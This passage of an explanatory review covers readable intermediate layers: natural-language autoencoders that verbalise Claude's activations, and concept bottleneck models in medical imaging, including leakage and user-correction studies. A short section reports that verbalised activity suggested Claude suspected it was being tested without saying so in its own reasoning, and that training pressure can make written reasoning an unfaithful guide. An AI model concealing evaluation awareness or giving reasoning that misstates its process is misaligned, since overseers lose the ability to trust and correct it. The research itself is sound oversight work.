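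A more direct test is to edit the text and see how the original model responds, much like intervening on a concept. Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text mentioned rabbits at the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits to mice, ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activity. Claude switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

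In another test, the user asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions said even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude had been choosing even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and adding the resulting difference made Claude choose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making Claude more likely to say a word in the edited text.

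These results show that the reconstructor gives "mouse" and "penalised" meanings that Claude's own processing can use. They are weaker evidence that the original text described what Claude was doing. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added activity may act like a new instruction, and so change the answer even if Claude never held the belief that the text attributed to it. Replacing Claude's activity with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding the difference, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did change the rhyme in an older Claude model, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

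Another way to test the plain meaning is to give the text to a reader that didn't train with the verbaliser, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activity at four to eight points in the document than when reading the document itself. Since Qwen3-8B could use the text without that joint training, much of the text's content must be in ordinary English. However, the verbaliser started out as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so the two may share habits that a person lacks.

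Longer training didn't always make the text more informative. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved greatly during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the text became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used to solve maths problems, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to a person with information that helps reconstruction more.

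They also added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Using these for 50 steps at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate, but using them throughout a long training run made the text vague and hedged. Vague claims are rarely false, so training for accuracy can also make the text less useful.

### How written reasoning differs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to find out how a model reached its conclusion. Researchers have found that training pressure on this text can make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Written reasoning is partly comparable to concept scores, because in both cases a later stage uses the readable layer, and a reward for the final answer doesn't require that layer to mean what it appears to mean.

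Written reasoning usually isn't a bottleneck, though. After writing out its reasoning, a language model still has access to the question and to its internal activations from processing the question, so its answer can depend on information it never wrote down.

The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence of such unwritten information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's text suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned it in its own writing. The rate on ordinary coding conversations was 4%, so results just above 5% are weak evidence. Šekrst and Geld add that the activity may represent that the prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief about being tested.

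Words are also harder to check than concept scores, because a radiologist can correct a bone-spur score but no one can supply the "true" next sentence of a model's reasoning. Researchers can reword a sentence or replace it with a false one, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have interpreted both versions correctly or used neither.

Text does have one advantage, because a language model has already learned ordinary English, and a private code has to displace the ordinary meanings or exist alongside them. The label predictor in a concept bottleneck usually starts with random weights, so it learns any code in the scores as readily as the intended meaning of "bone spur". But the translation networks had also started with ordinary English, and "punk" still came to mean "child".

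## What can an overseer conclude from a readable intermediate layer?

An overseer, such as a doctor using a diagnostic model or an engineer auditing it, can read the intermediate layer to understand a decision, correct it to change the decision, or check it for something the model shouldn't be using. Each use depends on different properties of the layer, so a model can be fit for one use but not another.

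### What each use requires

Reading the scores explains a decision only if each score measures the concept it is named for and the decision follows from the scores shown. To test the first condition, a developer can hide or change the evidence for a concept and see whether its score moves. On bird photographs, hiding the relevant body part often affected the score no more than hiding a different one. To test the second, the developer can replace the scores with the yes/no answers they stand for and switch off any side channel. If many decisions change, the displayed answers don't account for the original decisions.

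Correcting concept values works only if the label predictor responds properly to true values. An overseer can test this by entering true values on held-out data, both for a few concepts at a time and for all of them, because a partial correction can do harm even when a full one helps. Verghese and colleagues expect most real corrections to be partial, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and users can't verify them all. This test is rarely possible for a layer made of words.

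Checking is the most demanding use of the layer, because the overseer wants to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that skin-cancer models can rely on rulers and surgical pen marks in the photographs. The absence of any concept mentioning pen marks is reassuring only if the layer would look different in a model that used them. A developer could test this by training a model to rely on pen marks and asking overseers to find the fault from the layer alone.

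Passing one of these tests doesn't make the layer fit for the other uses. Concept embedding models, for example, can respond perfectly to corrections and still leak heavily. In the earlier example of a knee grade that counts signs of arthritis, a reader can follow exactly how two wrong concepts produced the right grade, but correcting only one of them makes the grade wrong.

A check can fail even when reading and correcting both work. Suppose a model recommends knee surgery from accurately measured concepts, and the hospital wants to know whether the patient's sex affects the recommendation. A search of the concept names would find nothing because none of them is "sex", but the concepts include height, pelvis width and bone size, which together largely reveal it. A probe trained to predict sex from the concept scores would detect this information, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses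 it. The probe would work even if the concept names were meaningless, so a layer that is useless for reading can still help with checking.

### A tumour grade that also encodes metastasis

Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy of the tumour. Its concepts are features that doctors routinely extract from biopsies, such as tumour grade, a rating of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't record. If the biopsy image contains some trace of that spread, training can encode it in the concept scores.

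Suppose the trace ends up in the "high grade" score. In this invented version, only patients whose cancer has spread need drugs that act on the whole body, and the model recommends those drugs when the score is above 0.9.

| True grade | Cancer has spread | Score for "high grade" | Recommendation | After correcting the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | 0.80 | surgery alone | drugs |
| high | yes | 0.97 | drugs | drugs |
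| low | yes | 0.93 | drugs | surgery alone |

A doctor comparing the first two patients would see two high-grade tumours, one scored with a little less confidence. She couldn't tell from the screen that the difference stands for metastasis. If she confirms the first patient's grade by setting the score to 1, the model recommends drugs for a cancer that hasn't spread. When she correctly changes the third patient's grade to low, she erases the label predictor's only sign of metastasis. She may even have a body scan that shows whether the cancer has spread, but the layer has no unit where she can enter the result.

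Parisini and colleagues conclude that leaky models may be unsafe for decisions like these. They advise developers to first train label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving to more complex ones. If none is accurate enough and no more annotations are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model with that data. If the biopsy contains no trace of metastasis, though, the model will just be less accurate.

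Corrections are safer when fixed rules connect the concepts to the answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how glioblastoma, a brain cancer, responds to treatment. For one patient whose cancer had progressed, the model predicted a complete response because it had underestimated the tumour's volume. After the researchers corrected two volumes, the model used clinical rules to recompute the percentage changes and thresholds, and its prediction changed to progression. Such rules leave little room for the model to encode other information in a volume.

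### What people do with the concepts

Simulated corrections usually assume an expert who knows which concepts are wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in a test on cancer images. Replacing every wrong concept with its true value raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues studied real users by asking 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 others to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Some worked alone, some saw the model's label, some also saw its six concepts, and some could switch those concepts on and off to see whether the label changed. The table gives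 the participants' accuracy.

| Task | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Seeing concepts improved accuracy over working alone in both studies, but never significantly over seeing only the label. Anyone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, and even the best groups scored only 3 points higher. The concepts did help people catch the model's errors in the email study, where participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. That difference is barely statistically significant.

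Participants corrected far less than simulated experts do. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts in the emails and 33% in the sparrows, and about a third of those who could edit never did. On sparrows, people were right on 88% of the items where they edited something and 79% of the others, while on emails editing made no difference. Excluding people who never edited raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to edit may be more careful, but doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion didn't help on emails.

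They conclude that concept models are most likely to help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and users interact with them. They caution that both tasks had only two possible answers and that they didn't systematically vary how accurate the concepts were. In the sparrow study, they excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those excluded were in the group without help. They then assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers, but the results were the same for the first 400, whom they had assigned at random.

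Bogani and colleagues trained both parts of their models independently, so their results don't show how people cope with a code created by joint training. Even with these models, the display showed participants only whether each concept was detected, while the label predictor received a graded score. The researchers had to warn participants in the instructions that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different labels.

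Specialists have not clearly done better. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology ten skin images each, along with a model that diagnosed seven of them correctly. Seven participants changed the model's concepts, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered its diagnosis. Participants who made changes were 78.6% accurate, and those who made none were 78.0% accurate.

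The experts agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they changed no concepts, which was more often than the model was right, but they had agreed with its original answer only 66% of the time on images where they made changes. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using corrections keeps trust in line with the model's accuracy. But the experts may have changed concepts because they already disagreed. Among 104 lay people playing blackjack with a similar model, those who changed concepts agreed with it more, without a significant gain in accuracy.

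Chanda and colleagues tested how a model's explanations affected 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma. The model looks for named features of melanoma, marks where it found them, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 66.2% without help and 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, an increase that could be chance. The explanation also raised their confidence by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. They agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses more often, 68% of the time instead of 63%, but this could also be chance. Every clinician saw the explanations last, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice.

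### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 people marked which concepts were present in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. The last column gives the accuracy of the guesses implied by the concepts the participants marked.

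| Concepts shown | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 28 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46 seconds | 63.6% |

People who saw example images instead of concepts correctly predicted the answer 60.0% of the time and needed only 12 seconds. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 32 concepts, and 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the recognition task included at most 32, so 32 isn't a threshold. At the slowest group's pace, checking all 112 concepts of a standard bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

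A list short enough for people to check is more likely to omit something the task needs, which makes a jointly trained model more likely to leak. Developers can avoid this by using a longer list and showing only part of it, but then the reader sees only part of what the label predictor uses.

### Whether a partial view is better than none

These studies give some support to Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a partial explanation is still useful. An overseer who can see the model's concepts, and not just an answer to accept or reject, may notice that the model has missed something obvious. Participants in the email study seem to have done this. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, also says that explanations help specialists detect models that rely on shortcuts.

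The opposing view is that a layer that looks complete can be worse than no layer. Parisini and colleagues warn that a leaky model gives an illusion of interpretability, and the cancer-imaging review finds that persuasive but wrong visual explanations can make clinicians overconfident. In the melanoma study, explanations increased trust much more clearly than accuracy, which fits this concern.

Much depends on whether users can see when the layer is wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people shown concepts they couldn't edit seemed more likely to reject a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong. This trend wasn't significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the trend in the group that could edit. If the trend is real, visible mistakes give users a reason to be careful, even if they sometimes reject a correct answer. Users get no such warning from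 a hidden code, so a crude layer with obvious mistakes may mislead them less than a leaky one with excellent concept accuracy.

None of these user studies compared a leaky model with a clean version of it, so they don't show how much harm misplaced trust does. The case for a partial layer is strongest when users know what it omits and how often the omitted part changes the answer. For example, the interface could show that switching off the unnamed units changes 30% of the model's predictions. The case is weakest when the layer is used for checking, because one missing factor can make the conclusion wrong however good the rest of the layer is.

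### Which checks people have tried in practice

The checks that follow from these uses have had very different amounts of testing with people.

| Check | Use | How far researchers have taken it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the label predictor's links with an expert's | reading | a radiologist's table for chest x-rays |
| Replace scores with yes/no answers, or switch off the side channel | reading | research datasets |
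| Let the intended users correct concepts | correcting | 12 dermatology experts, on images from a dataset |
| Ask people to find an unwanted influence | checking | small studies in which they chose concepts to remove |

The first check comes from *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), in which a radiologist rated the link between each concept and each disease as strong, weak or absent. Comparing a model's links with these ratings can expose an implausible rule, such as one that diagnoses a disease from an unrelated finding, but not a plausible rule applied to a score that measures something other than its named concept. In the cancer example, a strong link between tumour grade and treatment would look reasonable.

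For the last check, Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which people chose concepts to remove from models after the data had changed. Removing these concepts worked better than removing random ones and almost as well as retraining the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly proposes that clinicians correct concepts to find and suppress misleading artefacts in medical images. Both approaches require the unwanted influence to have its own concept. If pen marks were instead hidden in the score for "irregular border", an overseer would need the harder test, with a deliberately planted fault.

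Hospitals have tested concept explanations mainly to learn whether clinicians find them useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of such explanations. In the largest prospective study, 46 participants at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. This is encouraging for adoption, but a clinician can find an explanation useful without knowing whether the score behind it leaks. A better trial would let radiologists choose which concepts to review and correct, as *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* recommends, and then compare their diagnoses with those they make from the model's answer alone.
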